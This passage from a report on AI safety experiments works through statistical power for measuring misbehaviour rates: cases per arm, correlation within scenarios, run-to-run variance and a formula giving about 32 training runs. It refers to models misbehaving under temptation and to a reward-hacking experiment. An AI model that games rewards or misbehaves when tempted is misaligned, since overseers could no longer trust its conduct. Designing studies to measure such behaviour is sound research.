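Detecting smaller differences takes far more cases. Telling a 3% misbehavior rate from a 2% rate would take about 3,800 cases per arm, so tests on which hardly any model misbehaves are inefficient. In the shipping experiments, the prices were adjusted until the control model chose the charter about as often as the cheaper crew. Researchers could likewise adjust the strength of the temptation until models in arm A misbehave reasonably often.

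The 680 cases must be independent, so repeated conversations about one situation can't each count as a full case. *Story Imprinting* tested each model in 720 conversations with rude users, 60 in each of twelve scenarios. Results within a scenario tend to resemble one another, so the effective number of cases is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of conversations per scenario and r is the correlation between their results. If r were 0.1, the 720 conversations would be equivalent to about 104 independent ones. That would be more than enough to detect a rise from 0.9% to 16%, but not enough to distinguish 15% from 10%. The four-arm experiment therefore needs several hundred different scenarios.

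If arms C and D both came out at 10%, condemned misconduct could still be harmful. With 680 cases in each arm, a true difference of up to about three percentage points in either direction would be plausible. A developer who wants to rule out a smaller harm needs more cases.

Adding more test cases cannot make up for training each model only once. Two runs on the same text can differ because of document order or other random choices, as they did in the small reward-hacking experiment described earlier. If misbehaviour rates varied between identical runs with a standard deviation of three percentage points, two models with the same training data would differ by five points or more about a quarter of the time. More test cases would only measure that accidental difference more precisely.

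The number of runs needed in each arm follows from a similar formula:

runs per arm = 7.85 × 2 × (variance between runs + variance from testing) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The variance between runs is 0.0009, a standard deviation of three points, and testing each run on 680 cases adds about 0.00016. The experiment therefore needs about seven runs per arm, or eight after correcting for the small sample, for a total of 32. If the standard deviation between runs were only one point, two or three runs per arm might be enough, so the researchers should first train a few identical models to measure the variation.

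Each run should repeat the training on stories, preferably with a different sample of them, because repeating only the later stages misses the variation from that training. Khursheed and colleagues repeated their final reinforcement learning several times but trained each constitution into a model only once, which they list as a limitation of their comparison. Most of the shipping experiments also used a single run per condition because of the cost. Their designers recommend first running a cheaper trial that trains an existing public assistant on the documents to see whether they have any effect. This could show whether the stories and tests work before anyone pays for 32 runs.
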